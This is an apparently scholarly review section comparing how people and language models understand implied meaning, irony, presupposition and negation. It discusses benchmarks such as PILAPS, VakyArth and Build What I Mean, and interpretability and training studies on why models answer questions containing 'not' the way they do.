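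*Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs* (Kang, 2026) covers a wider range of implicatures. Kang gave 20 people and four models 36 short scenes, each with one intended interpretation and one alternative. For GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, Kang measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a text's probability, and counted an item as correct if the intended interpretation had the lower surprisal. These two models scored 44.4% and 55.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini answered directly and scored 80.6% and 86.1%, compared with 92.1% for people.

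Kang takes this as evidence that surprisal fails to detect pragmatic understanding. But no model was tested both ways, and the two tested with surprisal are much older and were not trained to follow instructions. Differences between the models could therefore explain the whole gap.

When answering directly in Kang's test, Gemini got all 15 literal items and 14 of the 21 implied ones right, while GPT-4o-mini got 14 literal and 17 implied items right. Neither model missed any "some" or "all" items. Most of their errors on implied meaning involved roundabout phrasings, such as "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board", where the intended answer is that she didn't paint it. Kang concedes that a reader could also leave open whether she did.

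## Implied meaning in dialogue

The tests of "some" and "or" gave models one or two sentences with almost no context. In a conversation, what a speaker implies often depends on several turns and on what the people want from each other. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on short written scenes and television dialogue, in English and Mandarin Chinese. When these models misunderstood a speaker, they mostly took the words literally, whereas models tested on PaCE mostly read too much into the words.

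*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2023) already found that the largest models were accurate on seven kinds of implied meaning, and that their errors, like people's, favoured the literal reading. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) found that most types of model did much worse than people on indirect answers, such as "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?", though training with a separate instruction for each example helped a great deal. Since then the best models have caught up with people on some of these tests, so weaker models now make most of the errors.

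### Written scenes and television dialogue

PILAPS has 943 multiple-choice items per language, of which 165 are short scenes written for testing. In one scene, John finishes a race far ahead of everyone, and a friend laughs and says, "You are so slow!" The model chooses what the friend meant: that John is an outstanding runner, that he is not a good runner, or that he needs new running shoes or a new computer.

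Another 60 items come from sitcoms, *The Big Bang Theory* for English and *My Own Swordsman* for Chinese, with the characters renamed and the scenes shortened. In one item, Alex suggests a massage for Ben's stiff neck, and Ben says he relishes the thought of a stranger rubbing oil on him. The correct answer is that Ben finds the idea unappealing, and the literal option is that he is enthusiastic. The remaining 718 items are indirect yes-or-no answers from LUDWIG.

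The models were Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three sizes of Qwen3 and three Llama 3 models, with their built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. Ten native speakers of each language answered the sitcom items. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the eight models. In the humour items, the task is to pick the ending that makes a joke work. In the maxims items, a speaker openly breaks one of Grice's maxims, as when a woman tells her date that she lives on the moon.

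| Phenomenon | English scenes | English sitcom | People, English sitcom | Chinese scenes | Chinese sitcom | People, Chinese sitcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 61.3 | 41.7 | 66.0 | 58.5 | 42.3 | 66.5 |
| Irony | 65.7 | 54.4 | 85.0 | 65.7 | 52.3 | 90.0 |
| Maxims | 68.3 | 52.7 | 79.0 | 58.3 | 49.0 | 91.0 |
| Deceit | 83.3 | – | – | 74.2 | – | – |
| Indirect speech | 86.7 | – | – | 80.8 | – | – |
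| Metaphor | 75.6 | – | – | 75.0 | – | – |
| Coherence | 74.3 | – | – | 72.7 | – | – |

The models averaged about 70% on the LUDWIG items in both languages. Guessing would give 50% on these items and on the coherence task, in which models judge whether two sentences make a sensible story.

Scores varied widely between models. On the English scenes, Gemini scored 97.5% and the smallest Llama 57.4%. Gemini also outscored the human participants on five of the six sitcom comparisons and came within a point of them on the sixth, Chinese maxims. Llama-3.3-70B got 10% of the Chinese sitcom jokes right, half the 20% expected from guessing among five endings.

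Cao and colleagues also grouped the models by their developers' main language. Models in the English group scored 66.1% in English and 56.3% in Chinese, while those in the Chinese group scored 67.4% in English and 70.7% in Chinese. Gemini, which is in the English group, scored less than a point lower in Chinese than in English, so the group's drop comes almost entirely from the Llama models.

### Counting literal errors

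Six of the seven tasks in the written scenes have labeled wrong options, so the researchers could sort the errors. Literal answers made up 78.92% of the errors in English and 65.95% in Chinese. The shares were lower in the sitcom items, at 52.35% in English and 47.02% in Chinese.

Those two sets of figures cover different tasks, so the table below includes only humour, irony and maxims, which appear in both settings. An added row shows how often the literal option was chosen, as a share of all answers, right or wrong.

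| Humour, irony and maxims (%) | Models, English scenes | Models, English sitcom | People, English sitcom | Models, Chinese scenes | Models, Chinese sitcom | People, Chinese sitcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 34.9 | 50.4 | 23.3 | 39.1 | 52.2 | 17.5 |
| Literal share of wrong answers | 71.3 | 52.4 | 41.7 | 58.0 | 47.0 | 14.5 |
| Literal answers out of all answers | 24.5 | 25.8 | 8.7 | 22.1 | 23.8 | 2.3 |

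The longer dialogue from sitcoms led models to make 13 to 15 more errors per hundred answers when identifying the implied meaning, but they chose the literal option barely more often. Nearly all the extra errors were of other kinds, such as picking an option that only repeats the scene's topic.

The models gave literal answers about three times as often as people in English and ten times as often in Chinese, though the Chinese figure for people rests on only 14 literal answers in 600. The gap is less clear among the strongest models. Gemini made 24 errors in 180 English sitcom answers and 18 in Chinese, and the share of its errors that were literal, 46.8% in English and 16.7% in Chinese, was close to people's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made about as many errors as people on the Chinese sitcom items, yet 65.6% of its errors were literal. So a model can match human accuracy and still lean towards literal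 answers, but the evidence on strong models is thin, with only 33 errors from DeepSeek and 18 from Gemini on the Chinese items.

"Literal" also covers several things in PILAPS. For a joke, it means a plain ending that isn't funny. When Jake has just broken up with his girlfriend and asks what the bright side is, the literal ending is "You will find someone better soon." In the deceit scenes, the literal answer is to believe a boy who claims a stomach ache to avoid eating sprouts. Someone who misses a lie has failed to understand people, but a lie doesn't imply its opposite in Grice's sense. Irony is a clearer case of implied meaning. In the English irony scenes, 93.7% of the errors were literal, although the literal option is only one of three wrong ones in the example about the race.

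The design of PILAPS helps explain its conflict with PaCE. Every option that PILAPS labels as literal is wrong, so the test can detect models that miss implications but is unlikely to detect models that invent them. PaCE also includes contexts where the literal option is right. The models differ too, and half of those in PILAPS have ten billion parameters or fewer.

Cao and colleagues also tried two prompts that make a model write before it answers. One asked for step-by-step reasoning and the other for the speaker's intentions, thoughts and feelings. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of errors that were literal readings by one to four percentage points in both languages and both settings, the same direction as the effect of thinking on "some" and "or". Its effect on sitcom accuracy was small and mixed.

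Asking about the speaker's mind lowered the literal share in all four comparisons and raised sitcom accuracy by about 4.6 points. The best of the three wordings asked what the speaker thinks or wants "beyond the literal meaning". That comes close to telling the model to avoid the literal option, which is always wrong on this test. Accuracy rose, so the models did find some of the right answers, but nobody has checked how many sincere remarks they would misread with the same prompt.

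### Conquering a fort by passing an exam

In *VakyArth*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Native speakers wrote 578 items about implicature, indirect requests, social conventions, words like "here" and "tomorrow", and the coherence of short passages. Five models with 8 to 111 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, labelled sentence pairs in an NLI test and translated into English.

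Many items depend on understanding conventional expressions. A Hindi-speaking teacher praises Rahul for passing his exam by telling him he has conquered a fort. A Tamil mother invites departing guests to stay for a meal by telling them to wet their hands and go. None of the five models understood the invitation. Two interpreted it as advice about hygiene and three as an instruction to go home and eat. All five also interpreted a Punjabi aunt's greeting to a latecomer, "The VIP has arrived", as a sincere welcome.

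In the multiple-choice items where one wrong option was clearly the literal one, models chose it in 59.1% of their wrong answers, compared with 33.3% if they had erred at random. The NLI results look more striking. The models answered entailment on 53.8% of the items whose correct label was contradiction, and contradiction on only 23.1%. They were right on 78.8% of the items whose correct label was entailment. Singh and colleagues conclude that models default to "the reading where the utterance means what it literally says".

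This reading of the numbers is plausible, but there are two other explanations. The models may lean towards the label "entailment", whatever the sentences mean. Checking this would require separate results for contradictions without figurative language, which the study doesn't report. The models may also not know the expressions. A model that has never seen the Tamil invitation can hardly avoid reading it literally, as a foreign visitor would. The study has no human baseline for the interpretation tasks and doesn't check whether the models know each expression when asked about it directly.

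The teacher's sentence literally entails that Rahul conquered a fort, so a model that accepts this inference is correct about the literal meaning. Its answer counts as a mistake because the label is based on what the teacher meant. Three worked examples may not be enough to show a model that this NLI test is about what the speaker meant rather than what the text literally says.

Even so, the models did badly on the NLI items. The correct answer was "contradiction" for 57.5% of them, so a program that always gave that answer would have beaten every model. The best model averaged 46%. Part of the difficulty may come from the script. Singh and colleagues wrote the items in Latin letters, as people often do online, and accuracy on the multiple-choice test rose from 70.6% to 76.5% when they repeated it in each language's own script.

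### Do models just match words?

Literal options tend to resemble the speaker's remark. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that models may choose them for this resemblance when uncertain, in which case the errors would reflect a habit of matching the remark rather than a preference for literal meaning.

PILAPS partly tests whether shared words are the main cause of errors, because some wrong options use a word from the remark in an irrelevant sense. In one scene, Dan accidentally trips Scott while the boys are playing. When Scott gets angry, Dan says, "Everybody's being wild," meaning that it was not his fault. The literal option is that all the boys were careless, and an associative option is that Dan likes to live in the wilderness. If shared words were the main cause, associative options should be chosen often. But in the English scenes with indirect speech, 95.3% of the errors were literal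 and only 4.7% were associative.

This rules out only the simplest form of matching, since a model can reject the wilderness option as absurd. The literal options often resemble the remark in meaning more than in wording. For example, "John is not a good runner" shares no words with "You are so slow!" Any option that states the literal meaning must be similar in meaning to the remark, so rewording the options cannot fully separate the two explanations.

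The NLI items in VakyArth remove the competing options but not the resemblance, because a hypothesis about Rahul winning a fort can repeat the premise's words. PaCE is better evidence against matching. Its literal options also resemble the sentence, as in "War is identical to itself", yet the models erred mostly by choosing the non-literal option. If resemblance strongly attracted all models, they should have erred mostly by choosing the literal one.

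### Literal Lisa and Pragmatic Pia

A task without answer options avoids the problem. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) presents Build What I Mean, a game in which a model follows written instructions to place coloured blocks on a grid. Some instructions omit a detail, such as the colour. After "Stack three blue blocks in front of the existing blue blocks," the speaker says to stack two blocks to the left of that tower. Most people would use blue. This inference goes beyond the words, and the speaker could cancel it by adding "in red".

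Each model works with two speakers, one after the other. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, 12 of them incomplete. Pragmatic Pia omits a detail only when the obvious inference is right. Literal Lisa's instructions are always true of the structure she has in mind, but in eight of her 12 incomplete ones the obvious inference leads to the wrong structure. The model sees the correct structure after every turn, so it can learn whether to rely on the obvious inference with each speaker.

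In the first version of the game, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. All three built more than 95% of the fully specified structures correctly and remained confident about them with both speakers. With Pia's incomplete instructions, they made the expected inference 89% to 98% of the time without being told to. These models, at least, go beyond the literal content of an instruction when it has a gap.

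On incomplete instructions, the models were also less confident with Lisa than with Pia, GPT by about 0.6 points, Gemini by about 0.3 and Claude by 0.1. Confidence fell only where there was something to infer, so GPT and Gemini seem to have distinguished the details the speaker gave from those they inferred. The difference between the two speakers was largest for people.

In the second version, a model could ask one question per turn. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. If the inference is right with probability p, then guessing is worth

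10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

points on average, while asking and then building correctly is worth 5. Asking therefore pays whenever p is below 0.75. With Pia, p is 1, and with Lisa it is one third. The table shows what each strategy would earn a builder who makes no other mistakes.

| Strategy | Points with Pia | Points with Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make the inference | 200 | 40 | 240 |
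| Ask about every incomplete instruction | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Ask Lisa but not Pia | 200 | 140 | 340 |

A real player would fall short of 340, since it takes a few failures to find out about Lisa. But none of the models moved clearly towards that strategy:

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6 |
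| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4 |

GPT, whose confidence had followed the speakers most closely, asked almost no questions and kept guessing. Gemini asked about almost every missing detail, regardless of the speaker. When the models were later asked to compare the speakers, they described Pia's instructions as more complete than Lisa's, although both speakers had left out details equally often. The models had recognized that working with Lisa went worse, but wrongly attributed this to less complete instructions.

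Bila and colleagues contrast this with people, who asked questions in 37.1% of turns with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia. Those figures cover only the 40 participants who asked any questions, half the sample. People also lost no points for asking and got no reply, so they had less reason both to ask and to hold back. They did adjust to the speaker, but only modestly, and they too asked Pia many unnecessary questions. The models' totals imply only four games each, so Claude's one extra question per game to Lisa amounts to a difference of four questions overall. The game does show that GPT's lower confidence did not lead it to ask, even though a question would have gained it more than eight points on average each time Lisa left something out.

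### Conveying a meaning and recovering one

Most of these tests treat the model as the hearer. Two studies from 2026 compare models as hearers and as speakers, and reach opposite conclusions.

Arai and Ren's benchmark DRInQ tests whether models can tell what an everyday question implies in a given scene. They report that models are better at writing such scenes than at interpreting them. GPT-4o had written scenes for the benchmark, and Arai and Ren gave 16 people the same task. Each writer received a question and an intention, such as using "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" as an insult, and had to supply a scene and the implied comment. One person imagined a husband asking his wife this after a failed home-cooked meal. GPT-4o wrote about an adult child mocking a parent's messy dining area.

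Raters found the scenes written by GPT-4o and by people about equally sensible and faithful to the intention. They judged GPT-4o's scenes more novel in 37% of comparisons and people's scenes more novel in 22%. But readers were more likely to understand the intended comment from the scenes people wrote.

The benchmark's figures don't clearly show that GPT-4o is better at writing implied meaning than at interpreting it. On the hard set of 400 items, the interpretation readers agreed on matched the one GPT-4o intended only 27% of the time, while GPT-4o as a reader chose the agreed interpretation 62% of the time. But this comparison is biased against writing, because the researchers picked hard items partly for a mismatch between the intended and agreed interpretations. In an ordinary sample, the two matched 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o's 82% as a reader on the full set, so the gap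 may be small or absent.

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, find that many models are better as judges than as speakers. Their tasks concern presupposition and logical deduction, not implicature. In one, a German question asks whether voters found out that the AfD party favours EU membership for Ukraine. The party doesn't favour it, so a good answer corrects the assumption. Models answer such questions as speakers, and as judges they decide whether a given answer accepted the false assumption, rejected it or left the matter unclear.

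In another task, Jan's mother buys a pear and two bananas, and then gives Jan either "the banana" or "a banana". "A" is right because "the banana" presupposes that there is only one. In the speaker role, the model chooses the word, and in the listener role, it judges whether a finished sentence is appropriate. The table gives some of the accuracies.

| Task | Model | As speaker (%) | As listener (%) |
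|---|---|---|---|
| False assumptions, first dataset | Mistral-7B | 2 | 33 |
| | GPT-4o | 84 | 78 |
| False assumptions, second dataset | Mistral-7B | 10 | 38 |
| | GPT-4o | 38 | 63 |
| Choice of word | Qwen3-14B | 42 | 98 |
| | GPT-4o | 67 | 92 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 82 |
| | GPT-5 | 100 | 86 |

Mistral's apparent advantage as a listener may not be real. The listener picks one of three labels, so guessing yields about 33%, whereas a speaker that never challenges the question scores zero. The choice-of-word task compares the roles more fairly because both have two options. In that task, the weaker models judge much better than they choose, while the newest models in the study choose better than they judge.

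The writer in DRInQ can invent any scene that makes the implication obvious, while a speaker who faces a false assumption has to challenge someone else's question. A model that accepts the assumption may have noticed that it was false and answered cooperatively anyway.

Sieker and Zarrieß also checked whether models succeed in both roles on the same items. On the first dataset, the answer had rejected the false assumption in 97.1% of the items GPT-4o judged correctly and in 3.0% of those it misjudged. They take this as a sign that the two abilities go together in GPT-4o. But if GPT-4o was judging its own answers, it would produce nearly the same figures by labelling almost every answer a rejection, even those that accepted the false assumption.

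## Questions with "not" in them

Dentella and colleagues left negation out of their comprehension questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested it on eight recent models in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They asked plain questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and then negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to the negated question. When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37.4% to 71.1% of the time, depending on the model.

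If the models misread "not", they are failing at literal meaning. But the question is also strange, and a hearer might reasonably take the "not" for a typing error.

### 105,048 pairs and three measures

The questions come from six existing benchmarks. PopQA and RippleEdits cover facts about the real world. PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds have questions about people in invented worlds, described in an accompanying text. The questions in GQA and PTR are about pictures, as in "What is the color of the clean shirt?" A program negated each question in four ways, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", and left the rest of the wording unchanged. The RippleEdits items are unfinished sentences that the model has to complete, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not".

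This produced 126,756 pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna, also one of the models under test, then checked whether each negated question was grammatical and unambiguous and whether the negation applied to the whole original question. Yoon and colleagues dropped the 17% of pairs that failed a check and kept about half of the remaining 105,048 for testing. Most of the rejected questions contained "never", which adds a claim about time. For example, "What is never the capital of India?" seems to be about all of history.

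The researchers then applied three measures in sequence:

1. Original accuracy is the share of plain questions that the model answers correctly.
2. The answer change rate is the share of those correctly answered questions for which the model gives a different answer after negation.
3. Category preservation is the share of the changed answers that are the right kind of thing, such as a city.

Of every 100 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 answered about 54 correctly in their plain form. It changed its answer to about 33 of those when they were negated, and about 31 of the new answers were the right kind of thing.

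| Model | Plain question correct (%) | Answer changed (%) | Changed answer of the right kind (%) | Answer changed, text benchmarks only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 94.3 | 39.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | 93.4 | 46.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 96.8 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 | 48.9 |
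| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 | 54.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 | 56.5 |

Llama and OLMo can't process images, so their averages cover only the four text benchmarks. The last column is a fairer comparison because it gives every model's average on those four. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answers less often than OLMo 3 7B, a small open model.

Each model's rate covers only the questions that model got right, so the rates don't compare models on exactly the same questions. They may also slightly overstate how well the models handle "not", because a changed answer can still be wrong. For example, if a footballer later became a coach, "coach" is a wrong completion of "His occupation is not", but it counts as a change.

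Models failed more often when they were more confident of their original answer, as measured by the probability they gave it. One would hope for the opposite, since someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital should find it easy to rule Madrid out. The trend holds on average across the six open models, but its strength and shape vary by model.

Models also favoured certain answers to negated questions. If a model usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not some country's capital, "What is not the capital of France?" is harder for it. Yoon and colleagues found that questions whose original answer was one the model favoured had a lower change rate than other questions in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark.

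### Does size help?

In 2023, larger models seemed to handle negation worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) reported on a contest to find tasks on which models do worse as they grow. One of the 11 winners was NeQA, a set of 300 two-option questions such as "A beagle is not a type of _____?", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". Small models guessed at random, while in several model families the larger ones did worse than chance. The larger models had learned that a beagle is a dog, so they answered "dog".

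Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, built a larger version of NeQA and explained the pattern as a mixture of two skills, answering the plain question and noticing the "not". Their explanation can be put as a formula. Let q be the probability that a model answers the plain question correctly, and s the probability that it takes the "not" into account. With two options, its accuracy on the negated question is

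sq + (1 − s)(1 − q).

If s is 0.1, raising q from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers accuracy from 42% to 18%, because the model gets better at choosing the wrong option. If s is 0.9, the same improvement raises accuracy from 58% to 82%. So more knowledge lowers accuracy when s is below one half and raises it when s is above. Zhang and colleagues found that models' ability to answer improved steadily with size, while their ability to notice the "not" stayed poor up to a certain size and then improved quickly. They tested four model families, and three got worse with size when given a bare question.

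In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) reported similar results on unfinished sentences such as "An expectorant isn't a type of". Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to supply a wrong word such as "medicine". Most models also scored below chance on NLI items with negation and near chance at telling synonyms from antonyms. Only the newest instruction-tuned models did better than chance on the NLI items.

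In *Negation: A Pink Elephant in the Large Language Models' Room?*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion with newer models. They took premises from two NLI datasets and paired each hypothesis with its negation, such as "There is someone jumping" and "There isn't anyone jumping". They left out hypotheses that the premise neither supports nor contradicts, so exactly one sentence in each pair follows from the premise. Nine models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families judged every sentence true or false in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian.

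The table shows how often a model gave opposite answers to the two sentences of a pair. The ranges cover the different datasets and languages.

| Model | Opposite answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 49–81 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 79–95 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 38–65 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 70–93 |

A model can give opposite answers and get both wrong, so these figures show only that the "not" affects its answers. But the gap in accuracy between negated and plain sentences also narrowed as models grew. This trend was strong for the longer, factual premises taken from Wikipedia and weaker for short picture captions. The 22-billion-parameter Mistral was an exception, often doing worse than the 12-billion one.

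The three Gemma models in Yoon and colleagues' test fit this newer pattern, with answer change rates of 39.1%, 47.4% and 62.6% from the smallest to the largest. The claim that larger models handle negation worse therefore holds for models from about 2022 but not for those from the last two or three years. But even the largest, Gemma 3 27B, repeated its original answer more than a third of the time.

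### Did the models think before answering?

Zhang and colleagues found that when prompts included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, larger models did better in every model family. Such reasoning might therefore matter a great deal for a question like "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Yoon and colleagues don't report a thinking setting for any model. Their analysis of the open models treats the answer as forming at the last word of the question, which leaves no room for reasoning first. It is less clear whether the two commercial models reasoned before answering. Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model runs with "adaptive thinking" unless the developer turns it off, so it may have done so for some answers. OpenAI's guide lists six settings for GPT-5.6, from "none" to "max", and Luna could have run on any of them. Luna is also the cheap tier of its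 family, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* page compares it with the earlier "nano" models. Its 48.0% is therefore weak evidence about the best models of late 2026 and supports no definite conclusion about models that think at length.

### From "not" to "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues studied how "not" changes a model's answer by examining the internal computations of four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. These models keep a long list of numbers for each word and update it in every layer. Attention heads move information from one word's position to another, and neurons transform the information at a single position. The model computes the first word of its answer from the numbers at the last position of the prompt.

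Their main method is activation patching. The researchers run the plain and the negated question, copy one piece of internal activity from one run into the other, and measure how far the model's preference moves. On their scale, 100% means that the change accounts for the whole difference between the two questions. They used only cases in which Gemma had found a suitable alternative. The process has several steps:

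1. In layers 8 to 11, attention heads carry information from "not" to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". Patching this route moves the preference by 15.1%.
2. In layers 22 to 25, information passes from those words to the last position, with an effect of 21.9%. The direct route from "not" to the last position has an effect of only 1.3%.
3. At the last position, the "not" shifts the numbers in much the same direction whatever the question is about. The average similarity to the mean shift is 0.853, where 1 would be identical. Yoon and colleagues call this shift the negation signal. It does not yet specify an alternative.
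4. Some heads that had been drawing on "Spain" attend to it less, so the model retrieves "Madrid" more weakly. In one head, attention to such words fell from 36.3% to 8.6%.
5. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
6. A small set of neurons favours a particular city. They tend to favour the same one even when the original answer differs.

The last step explains why the model favours certain answers. The network lowers the score of the original answer and raises that of a stock alternative relative to it, whether or not the two are the same city.

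Interventions support much of this account. Subtracting the negation signal at layer 25 returned Gemma 3 12B to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Resetting five heads and 256 neurons to their values for the plain question moved the preference 35.2% of the way back, compared with 2.2% for randomly chosen components.

The evidence for a single strong signal comes mostly from the Gemma models. At the layers chosen for the comparison, subtracting the signal raised the share of original answers from 13.8% to 40.1% in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 and not at all in Llama 3.1, though the layer used for Llama wasn't its best one.

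The 256 neurons promote an alternative such as "Paris" mainly by making the original answer, "Madrid", less probable. When the researchers doubled the change that "not" causes in these neurons, the original answer became nearly 4,000 times less probable. The alternative also became less probable, but only by a factor of about three, so its probability rose relative to that of the original answer.

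The same steps took place more weakly when Gemma failed. Attention to words like "Spain" fell from 38.1% to 17.2% in failures, compared with 8.6% in successes. Yoon and colleagues then strengthened the relevant changes in 606 cases where Gemma had repeated itself, and it still repeated itself in 57.6% of them. So weak suppression explains a good part of the failures but probably not all.

The results also don't support one step in their explanation for the effect of confidence. If a confident answer survives because the model retrieves it more strongly, the heads that retrieve it should support that answer more in the failures. Three of the four models showed no clear difference, and in the fourth the support was weaker in the failures.

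### Training a stronger "not"

Yoon and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). A logit is the score a model gives each possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. ALiT takes the change that "not" already causes in the scores and exaggerates it:

target = plain scores + β × (negated scores − plain scores), with β at least 1.

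Suppose Madrid and Paris score 10 and 6 after the plain question, and 8 and 7 after the negated one. The "not" has lowered Madrid by 2 and raised Paris by 1, but Madrid still has the higher score. Madrid led by 4 on the plain question, so ALiT multiplies these changes by the smallest β that gives Paris a lead of 4. That lead is (6 + β) − (10 − 2β) = 3β − 4, which reaches 4 when β is about 2.7. The model then learns to produce scores of roughly 4.7 for Madrid and 8.7 for Paris. The correction is larger when the original answer is more confident. A second term in the training penalises changes to the answers to plain questions.

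The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA. Its answer change rate on unseen PopQA questions rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. The table gives the results on the other five benchmarks, which were not used in training. Diversity is low when a model keeps giving the same answer to different negated questions.

| Training | Answer changed (%) | Right kind of answer (%) | Diversity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
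| None | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| ALiT | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| Learning a given alternative | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
| Penalising the original answer | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| Preferring an alternative to the original | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |

The other three methods made the model change its answers at least as often as ALiT did, but two of them often produced the wrong kind of answer, and the third made the model repeat a few stock replies. ALiT barely changed accuracy on the plain questions or average performance on four general tests.

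ALiT had less effect on questions whose original answer is also the one Gemma favours. The change rate rose from 34.2% to 40.2% on those questions and from 53.2% to 67.1% on the rest. (Both final figures are far below the overall rates of 85.0% and 96.6%, presumably because the benchmarks are weighted differently.) ALiT exaggerates the model's own correction, but it doesn't add a check for which answer the question rules out.

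### A correct reading that later layers override

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) traces the fault to a different source. The researchers gave 648 pairs of prompts to six base models, each with about seven billion parameters and no instruction tuning. In one pair, the first prompt begins "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and the second has "indeed" in place of "not". The researchers compared the models' scores for two continuations, such as "dog" and "frog".

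The models preferred the right word 92% to 97% of the time with "indeed" and only 45% to 58% of the time with "not". Sensitivity, the share of pairs in which "dog" became more likely relative to "frog" when "not" replaced "indeed", was 95% to 98%. So "not" nearly always shifted the models toward the right word, but only about half the time enough for them to prefer it. Sensitivity is easy to pass, because a model that moves from 1% "dog" to 40% "dog" passes and still answers "frog".

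The formula for NeQA helps to interpret scores near 50%. Llama 3.1 scores 95.2% with "indeed" and 50.5% with "not", which gives an s of about 0.5. The model behaves as if the "not" counted in about half of the items. It isn't guessing, since its score with "indeed" shows that it knows the animals well.

Zhou and colleagues trace the failures to attention in the middle-to-late layers, which brings in words that commonly go with "amphibian" whether or not the sentence negates it. To test this, they restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards so that the last position could draw only on itself and the first token. Accuracy on questions with "not" rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral, and the highest accuracy among the six models was 68.7%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever layer worked best on the same prompts. Even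 so, about a third of the answers stayed wrong, so attention in these layers can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers also asked whether a model builds a representation of "not gas" or only suppresses "gas". They found signs of both in Llama 3.1. In more than 80% of examples, attention in the middle layers promoted words related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas" or "inland" for "not located near the ocean". In more than 30%, it suppressed words related to the phrase without "not". The test behind the 80% figure was generous, because an example counted if one related word appeared among the top ten in any of nine layers.

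Yoon and colleagues, by contrast, emphasise that the model suppresses the negated answer and then gives a stock alternative. The two accounts may differ because the studies used different prompts. "Not gas" leaves solids and liquids, so the model has a definite idea to build, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world, with nothing in the phrase to favour one over another. Both studies found that the "not" affects the network even when the answer is wrong, which rules out the simplest version of the claim that models ignore negation.

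### Is "Madrid" a mistake?

Hardly anyone would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?" to learn the answer. A hearer who assumes, as Grice did, that people ask questions for a purpose may conclude that the "not" is a slip and answer "Madrid". On this view, a model that answers "Madrid" has registered the "not" but discarded it because the speaker can't have meant it. The model would then be putting implied meaning ahead of literal meaning, as models did with "War is war" in the logic class.

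The benchmark's design allows for this, because the checking model was instructed to judge grammar and ignore naturalness and plausibility in conversation. The effect of confidence also fits, since a better-known answer is more likely to be the one someone was trying to ask for. But that effect fits weak suppression equally well.

*Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (Jang, Ye and Seo, 2022) had already suggested something similar to this objection, that large models treat a negating word as a grammatical error and ignore it. The paper attributed this to the rarity of such words in training text rather than to a charitable guess about the speaker, and did not test the idea. Its prompts asked for "the incorrect answer" or "an inappropriate ending", which are unlikely to be mistakes. GPT-3 models still averaged about 50% over the original and negated prompts, as they would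 if they treated the two alike. The best method for models scored 31.3 percentage points below three 13-year-olds.

People don't automatically ignore an odd "not", either. McKenzie and colleagues concede that NeQA's wording is slightly odd, but human answers to a sample of the questions matched the answer key 98% of the time. The two options help because "dog or pigeon?" makes it clear that this is a quiz, and an open question doesn't have this clue. Yoon and colleagues had three people judge whether a sample of the negated questions was valid, but didn't have anyone answer them, so we don't know how many people would say "Madrid".

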